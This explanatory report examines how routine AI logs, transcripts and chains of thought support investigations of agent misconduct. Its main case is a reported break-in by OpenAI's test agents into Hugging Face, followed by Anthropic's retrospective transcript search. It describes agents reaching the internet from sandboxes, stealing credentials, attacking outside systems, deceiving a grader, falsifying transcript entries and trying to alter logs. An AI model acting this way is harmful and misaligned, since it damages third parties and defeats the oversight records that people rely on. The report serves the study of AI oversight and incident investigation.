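# Using routine AI logs to investigate an AI system's conduct

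## What AI systems record and what an investigation needs

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep logs of what those systems do. They use the logs to score tests, find faults, bill customers and meet legal duties. When someone suspects a system of misconduct, these routine logs are often the main evidence, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

Most of the difficult cases involve agents. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, which acts over many steps towards a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and traces the loop step by step. When a request arrives, a program around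 the model, called the runtime, assembles a list of messages: standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions, and the request itself. The model receives the list and returns text. If that text contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the runtime executes it, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. By then the list holds nearly everything that went into the model and came out of it. The user may have seen only the last message, because the runtime's settings determine how much it displays.

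An invented case makes the records easier to compare. A small company runs an agent on a server whose disk is nearly full. On 3 March an employee types a request to free up some space. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one named "old_snapshots", deletes it and reports that it has freed 400 gigabytes. The folder held the backups of the customer database. A synchronisation program then deletes the second copy, held at a cloud storage provider, so that the two locations match. Nobody notices until 14 April, when the database fails and the administrator looks for a backup to restore. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a similar real accident from 2024, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

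### The records an agent leaves

An action log is a time-ordered record of an AI system's tool calls, commands, network requests and file changes. The system's operator normally holds the log, uses it to find faults and control costs, and decides how long to keep it. The log can contain few details of each action. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open format for such logs that is still in development, recommends recording the name of each tool the agent uses, but the operator has to switch on recording of the call's arguments and result. For calls to the model itself, the format recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that developers use to measure and bill usage), and by default it leaves out the instructions, inputs and outputs. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this content is sensitive and often large,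 storing it costs money, and regulation may restrict who can see it.

With those defaults, the administrator in April would learn that the agent used its command-line tool nine times on 3 March and that no call returned an error. The log would not include the command that deleted the folder. If the company had turned on logging of the tool's arguments, the log would contain the command and its time, leaving little to dispute about what happened on the server. It still would not contain the employee's request or what the agent had read about the folder beforehand.

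For that the administrator needs the transcript, the saved message list from one run of the loop, which contains the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, and sometimes the model's reasoning. The operator has a copy if its runtime saves sessions. The model's developer often has another, because an agent that uses a model on the developer's servers sends the list there at every step. Developers keep this text largely to catch abuse, and their retention period, the time they keep a record before deleting it, is short. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for business customers who connect their own software to its models, with exceptions for separate agreements, policy enforcement and legal duties. Consumers can also delete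 a chat at any time, and the company then clears it from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

In the disk-space case, the transcript would show the wording of the request, the folder listing the model received, and whether the model opened a note in the folder reading "only copy, do not delete" before it issued the command. An investigator could therefore tell whether the folder's name misled the model or the model disregarded a warning. But each transcript covers only one run. If the employee had told the agent in February that it could delete anything more than a month old, that permission would be in a different transcript. Ezell and colleagues describe the same gap for browser agents, where the log of a session may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier one.

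Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model writes this text itself, whereas the runtime writes the action log. Developers may keep the chain of thought to debug and monitor their models, for about as long as the rest of the transcript, but they might not share it. Ezell and colleagues count it among the information that developers and deployers can have while users and outside researchers lack it. It can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program. But they also cite 2023 research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produces a model's output, and 2025 research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

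Suppose that just before the deletion, the agent wrote that the snapshots looked old and that the cloud copy would remain. This sentence gives the administrator a good lead, a false assumption about the synchronisation program, and the rest of the transcript may show where the assumption came from. The sentence does not prove that the assumption caused the deletion, since the agent might have issued the same command after writing something else. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. In the survey's example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any evidence to support it.

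Agents also act on systems that belong to other people, and these systems keep their own logs. A storage provider, website or email service typically records access for security and billing, and sets its own retention period. OpenAI warns customers that data its tools send to third-party services falls under those services' policies. These logs are useful to an investigator because neither the agent nor its operator controls them. That independence matters even more when the outside party is the victim, as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. For the deleted backups, the storage provider's log would show which account removed the second copy, and at what minute. It would not show whether an agent, an employee or an automatic clean-up script on the server had triggered the removal, because all three would leave the same entry.

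A model's internals are its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and whatever it computes while running, as distinct from the text and actions it produces. The developer normally holds the weights and keeps them because they are the product. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each piece of text it processes, are seldom kept after the run. Caches are the closest thing to a routine store of them. OpenAI, for example, may keep some of these numbers in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them, to avoid computing them again. A developer that still has the weights and the full text can recompute activations later by running the text through the model. Evidence from internals therefore usually depends on someone having kept the transcript and on knowing exactly which model ran. In the case of the deleted backups, if the available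 methods for reading internals are good enough, this evidence might indicate whether the model was treating the folder as a backup when it issued the command, but it could not show that the command ran.

Resampling needs less access. The investigator runs the model again from a chosen point in a stored transcript, often after editing it, to see whether its conduct changes. For example, the investigator could change the folder's name to "database_backups" in the listing, run the model a hundred times from there and count the deletions. If they became rare, the old name was probably part of the cause. The test requires the same model version and settings. Even then, according to OpenTelemetry, fixing the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choices) only makes the same result more likely.

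### Why a good monitor can leave a poor record

Monitoring means watching for known problems as they occur, while investigation means establishing afterwards what happened, why, and whether it happened elsewhere. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, use "monitoring" more broadly, to cover both detecting incidents and preserving the context that a later analysis will need. In practice, preserving context is easy to neglect, because a detector can discard nearly all its data once it has produced a result. A monitor on the company's server might sound an alarm when the disk fills up, a tool call fails or costs jump. That alarm would not have sounded on 3 March, when the disk emptied, every call succeeded and the run cost little.

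An operator also cannot rely on alarms to identify which records to save. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. These incidents need not involve an agent, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate for agent misconduct. But it suggests that an operator who saves records only after an automatic alert would lose many of them.

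An investigator has to explain more than a monitor does. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in what an agent does, without claiming that it has a human-like mind. For the backups, a system factor might be a runtime that never requires confirmation before a deletion. The folder's name and the agent's broad permissions would be contextual factors, and deleting the folder without looking inside would be a cognitive error. Each kind of cause needs a different fix. In their scheme, user prompts and outside information help mainly to identify contextual factors, while reasoning text, the agent's actions, and details such as times and identifiers help identify all three.

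Missing inputs hinder an investigation most. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe what happened, but as Ezell and colleagues point out, they do not establish whether the model failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. The note in the backup folder raises the same question, and a log of tool names is not enough to answer it.

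Even a full transcript may lack timestamps. The sample message list in OpenTelemetry's format gives the messages in order, each with a role and content but no timestamp. The order is enough for someone debugging the run, but if a clean-up script was also deleting files that night, the administrator needs to know the minute each command ran, on a clock that can be matched with the storage provider's.

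Logs may also be deleted before an investigator needs them. Under a 30-day retention rule, a transcript from 3 March has been gone for twelve days by 14 April. Some customers have also had agreements under which the developer keeps no content at all. Anthropic restricted that option for its most capable models in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling 30 days of data essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. That reasoning supports a retention period suited to monitoring, which may be too short for an investigation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had responded with a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. The customer's data stays on infrastructure that the customer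 controls, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a plan for enterprise customers to hold the stored data themselves, with zero retention for eligible customers until the plan takes effect. The 30-day requirement remains for other customers, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. These arrangements may detect misuse well and still leave the developer with no transcript to read. If a transcript survives, the customer has it or holds the key to it, so an investigator has to ask the customer for access.

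A record may also fail to identify the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's version only when available, and a product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, but its name did not change. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. If the developer had replaced the agent's model in late March, an April rerun that did not delete the folder would prove very little about the run that did.

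Selective recording is harder to notice, since some records survive. Anthropic deletes data from its Mythos-class models after 30 days unless its automated safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. That rule suits monitoring for misuse by people. A request to free disk space looks harmless, so its transcript would probably be deleted. Investigators also can't calculate the rate of bad runs from flagged runs alone, because the ordinary runs have been deleted.

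Finally, the agent may be able to change the record. For example, an agent told to free disk space could delete its own logs without meaning to hide anything. Sidhu and colleagues propose storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the work they surveyed, which was hand-picked and only partly peer-reviewed.

### From one server to everyone's records

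To learn whether the same thing happened elsewhere, the developer would need a retrospective search of stored records for conduct that nobody noticed at the time. It could search other customers' transcripts for runs in which the agent deleted the last copy of something. But those customers supplied their text to get work done, and the developer kept it to catch abuse, so the search may be prohibited by purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one. Even a permitted search needs a scope that specifies which systems, dates, kinds of record and questions it may cover. Sidhu and colleagues want logs that are detailed enough to trace an incident but contain as little personal data as possible, and they concede that these aims conflict.

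Seven cases from AI companies, research, law and the courts bear on three questions. The first is whether a record can serve a purpose it wasn't made for, such as whether a log of tool names can show who deleted a folder. The second is who may use the record, and for what, if the second deleted backup belongs to a stranger. The third is what model internals add, such as whether they could show if the model overlooked a warning or disregarded it.

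## The Hugging Face break-in: reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its part a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face and OpenAI then each reconstructed what had happened, largely from routine records, as did a small outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study risks from advanced AI. Their accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details, the agents' motives and how far to trust the records.

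### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

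Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. From 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks found that Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, let them reach the internet and leave messages for other agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board.

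Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without using the vulnerabilities, but in their chains of thought they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI used no such grader, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Hundreds of them instead worked on ways to deceive the grader they imagined, and some turned to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. On 11 July agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands. By the time the company shut them out on 13 July, about 700 agents had joined the break-in, and they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

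### What each company could see

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own security monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues later ran into the same kind of filter at OpenAI, which gave them a version of its model without the filter.

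Hugging Face followed up on 27 July with a technical timeline. According to its description of the method, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox they had used, matched them to commands, and compared them with its platform's logs. The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered. It also covers more than the intrusion itself. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* include 3,779 actions on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day.

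Hugging Face could not tell from this whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders traced the activity to an outside storage account that the agents had used, found Hugging Face credentials there, and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing details that appeared in both sets of records.

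### Warnings that OpenAI already had

In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' conduct back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a message in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who responded connected the alarm to ExploitGym and to the agents' message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

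On 4 July the agents' traffic caused Artifactory to go down. Responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. The responders rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again the next day.

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's records contained the main warning signs, and some of its staff had read them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. More detailed logging would not have solved that problem. OpenAI has since searched millions of other runs for similar conduct, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

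It is harder to say whether the on-call staff made a bad decision. OpenAI selected these events after it knew how they ended, and it gives no count of similar alarms that proved harmless. The missing count also weakens its claim that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, so the new version would be expected to catch it. Without a false-alarm rate, outsiders cannot tell whether staff would have acted on the alert.

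### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit. OpenAI then invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for six days in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and by the last visit had raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

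OpenAI set the scope of the investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It chose these dates because agents first gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The rebuild of Artifactory had cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

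The agreement listed seven questions. Six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark.

| Question | Answer from Wijk and colleagues | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts; OpenAI's statements about the research model |
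| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use only one specified vulnerability | Transcripts |
| What were the key actions, in order? | A message board from 8 July, stolen credentials on 10 July, the attack from 11 July | Message board and transcripts, with estimated times |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most hoped to learn about the grader, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope | Chains of thought, which an AI model sorted |
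| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from the grader and automatic security checks, rarely from people | AI searches of the transcripts |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects involving hundreds of agents | Message board and transcripts |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Transcripts; an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of target programs are impossible to exploit as intended |

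The team had two main sources. One was a copy OpenAI made of the main message board on 20 July, which contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because the agents split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

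The transcripts can explain an entry that an action log leaves ambiguous. The agents used directory names as messages, and OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory to 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a directory. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. In their account, the agent that founded the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create directories, and made several as tests. It asked other agents for help only after concluding that its task was impossible. If both accounts describe the same agent, the 16:01 entry records a test, which would be hard to tell from a message using the log entry alone.

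Other differences have no such explanation. Both reports describe an agent finding Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues count two. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published their own, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking that report's claims.

### Testing the coverage

Transcripts selected by searching for suspicious words may leave out most of what happened. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test how complete the set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and for only three of those could the investigators find the transcript of the agent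 who wrote the message.

OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter to the transcripts in the set. Allowing for matches the search missed, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's address and the two letters that began nearly every message. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these were also in the earlier set.

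The investigators sampled another 100 messages and had an AI model search for the exact action that produced each one. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found the probable author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or was missing a stretch of activity. It could not identify the author of one message. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so at least one of its counts is wrong.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity that week, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

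The 99 identified authors indicate what share of the relevant agents the set included, and the 93 identified actions indicate how complete those agents' transcripts were. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure extends down to about 95%, and the interval for the second runs from about 86% to 97%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a fair best estimate of the share of agents included, but slightly more than this sample can guarantee.

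The test would also have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the message board, because both the search and the sample depended on the board. The investigators looked for other channels and found several, including files that agents exchanged through outside services, but judged that these carried a small minority of the messages. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory were on the main board.

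The wider search changed the findings. In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the third visit, they could trace almost any message to its author and follow a project from one agent to the next. They also learned during that visit that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

### Missing times, lost stretches and false entries

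The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints it. They assumed that every step between two of these moments took equally long. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 15:00, with 100 steps in between, their method put the fiftieth step at 14:30, even if one slow command had taken up most of the hour.

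The estimated times agreed well with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Small errors hardly affect an account of which day the attack began, but they matter when determining which agent did something first. For instance, three agents appeared to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose method spread on the board, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the estimated times were wrong.

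Some activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' containers (small, separate computing environments) sometimes reset. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent wrote that it saw messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board. Readers cannot check this estimate because OpenAI redacted part of the method behind it and the details of how resets worked.

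False entries are a more serious problem than gaps because nothing marks them as false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, agents falsified tool calls, so the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. The investigators regard this as a minimum because their AI search missed at least one case they knew about. Every example they found was a small, obvious test. In the chains of thought they read, agents that discussed tampering wanted to deceive the grader and did not mention human investigators. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and looser criteria gave figures around 50%.

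Many agents also wanted to delete or rewrite earlier entries, especially those showing they had seen a flag they were not supposed to have. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case up to 13 July. They argue that the tests they saw fall far short of tampering good enough to erase its own traces, and that they would expect to find some attempts in between. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search that was already missing simpler cases. It also applies only to the period they studied, and agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board.

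OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Neither report resolves this conflict. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. In the second case, the log would accurately record a false result, which an investigator could easily mistake for a true one.

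Hugging Face's platform logs could help confirm any agent command that reached the company. For most of what happened inside the test environment, investigators had only OpenAI's records, and the agents had been trying to alter some of those.

The investigators also could not question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and, by its own account, barred its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out resampling. With access to the model, an investigator could have taken the transcript of an agent about to join the attack, removed the messages from other agents, and counted how many of 100 reruns still joined. This would have shown how much the other agents' encouragement mattered.

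In one such experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products, which suggests that the bare test setting contributed a great deal to such attacks. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model.

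### An analyst that had taken part

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 long transcripts, more than they could read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model flagged relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote summaries. The investigators checked excerpts by hand, but the summaries ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators admit that they often had to rely on the model's findings without verifying them.

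The investigators caught the AI analysts making serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

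Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. They also point out that reading many transcripts of agents working together against the rules might have made the model more likely to side with the agents. One way to test for this would be to repeat some of the searches with an unrelated model, such as the one Hugging Face used.

The unreliability affects some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes mostly from simple text matching, which anyone with the data could repeat. When the model finds that an agent did something, a person can check the transcript. Negative findings are weaker because the model may have missed what it was searching for. One search found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about the attack, and none that tried. The true number that considered it could easily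 be higher. The finding that agents rarely wrote about evading people is uncertain for the same reason.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. They had an AI analyst label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Most agents had written about both, so the ranking depends heavily on the AI analyst's judgement, and the investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely. The labels are also based on what the agents wrote, which may not reflect their actual motives.

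Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. That defence of using AI is convincing for a first reading of the evidence, but less so for conclusions that could lead to blame, which someone would need to check against the original entries. But the investigators wrote much of the report away from OpenAI's offices, and in several places they note that they could no longer check which agent had written a passage or whether it had carried out its plan.

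### Who set the terms

OpenAI, whose conduct was partly at issue, agreed the questions, set the dates and supplied the data. It could also redact any information that was not already public. The investigation covered what the agents did but left out most of what OpenAI did. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the alarm on 27 June and the decision to let the test continue.

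OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the terms of their work. They marked its redactions and declared that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers still lose evidence, because the private version quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought and OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed 30 in the original wording. The investigators paraphrased others, sometimes without being sure what the original meant. They also changed the drafts in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone.

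The investigators give the strongest reason for doubt in a footnote, where they write that they knew a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

They defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while it was still investigating, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and made its researchers available during a busy period. The history of the data partly supports them, since outside scrutiny improved the evidence even though OpenAI controlled access to it. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records but offered to carry on without it if they could state the limitations. OpenAI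 accepted, saying that the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble. After the test on 100 messages showed how much was missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own larger sample and supplied most of what they asked for.

But OpenAI could have refused at that point, and the investigators would then have had to publish conclusions based on about 30% of the relevant activity. A right of access that did not depend on an invitation would have protected them against a refusal and given them less reason to worry about being invited back.

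## Searching old transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed

The outside investigators at OpenAI knew which company the agents had attacked and in which week. A retrospective search starts without those facts, so the searchers must choose which records to open without knowing whether any contain an incident. The Hugging Face break-in led both Anthropic and OpenAI to search their stored records this way. Anthropic has published figures for the main stages of its search. OpenAI has published fewer, but people outside the company searched the public internet for traces of its agents, and their findings provide a partial check on its review.

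### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff went through transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude, the company's model, could have reached the internet. They saw signs of a problem the same day and stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs.

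All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Each exercise gave the model a fictional company to break into and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

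Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so spot checks are unlikely to help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six, and a 1% sample would have had a 94% chance. Anthropic also had real-time monitoring, but it told Reuters that it had not used it "for this threat surface" because of a misunderstanding with a partner.

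Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Without the transcripts, the incidents would probably have stayed unknown. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic could find it only because it had kept the transcripts for about three months, which a 30-day retention limit would have prevented.

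In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company's staff found a batch of runs that the July search had missed and that had also had internet access. The batch included one more incident, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, working on another of Irregular's exercises, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test setup prevented this. It then found a route to the internet, gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information.

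In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic attributes the omission to its July search method. It had many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on a search run by AI agents. The search missed the batch, so those transcripts never reached the stage where a human or AI judges whether a transcript shows misconduct.

Leaving transcripts out of a search can miss more incidents than careless reading does. Suppose a search covers 75% of the transcripts that contain incidents, and its reader recognises 90% of the incidents it sees. The search then finds 67.5% of them. A perfect reader would raise that to 75%, while covering every transcript with the same reader would raise it to 90%. Better models may improve the reading, but someone still has to know where the company's transcripts are, which test environments could reach the internet, and which partner ran them. Anthropic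 had been wrong for months about which environments could reach the internet.

### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

Anthropic responded by widening the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. The new set included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many tests unrelated to hacking. It also included transcripts from reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns by trial and reward, and the logs of subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts.

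A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 1.9% of the total. It found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports no other case of similar or worse severity.

For the remaining 472 million transcripts, that result depends entirely on the first scan. The scan suited the incidents Anthropic already knew about, because a public address in a supposedly sealed test is a good sign that something has gone wrong. But a model that damaged an internal server might never contact a public address, and the scan could then have discarded its transcript before Claude saw it. Because the search was for one kind of misconduct, its result doesn't show that the whole archive is free of misconduct.

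Filtering so heavily saves staff time. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had to clear 9,200 false alarms to find seven real runs. Requiring clearer evidence before flagging a transcript reduces that number, but it usually means missing more real cases. Anthropic does not report how often Claude raised a false alarm or how many transcripts people read.

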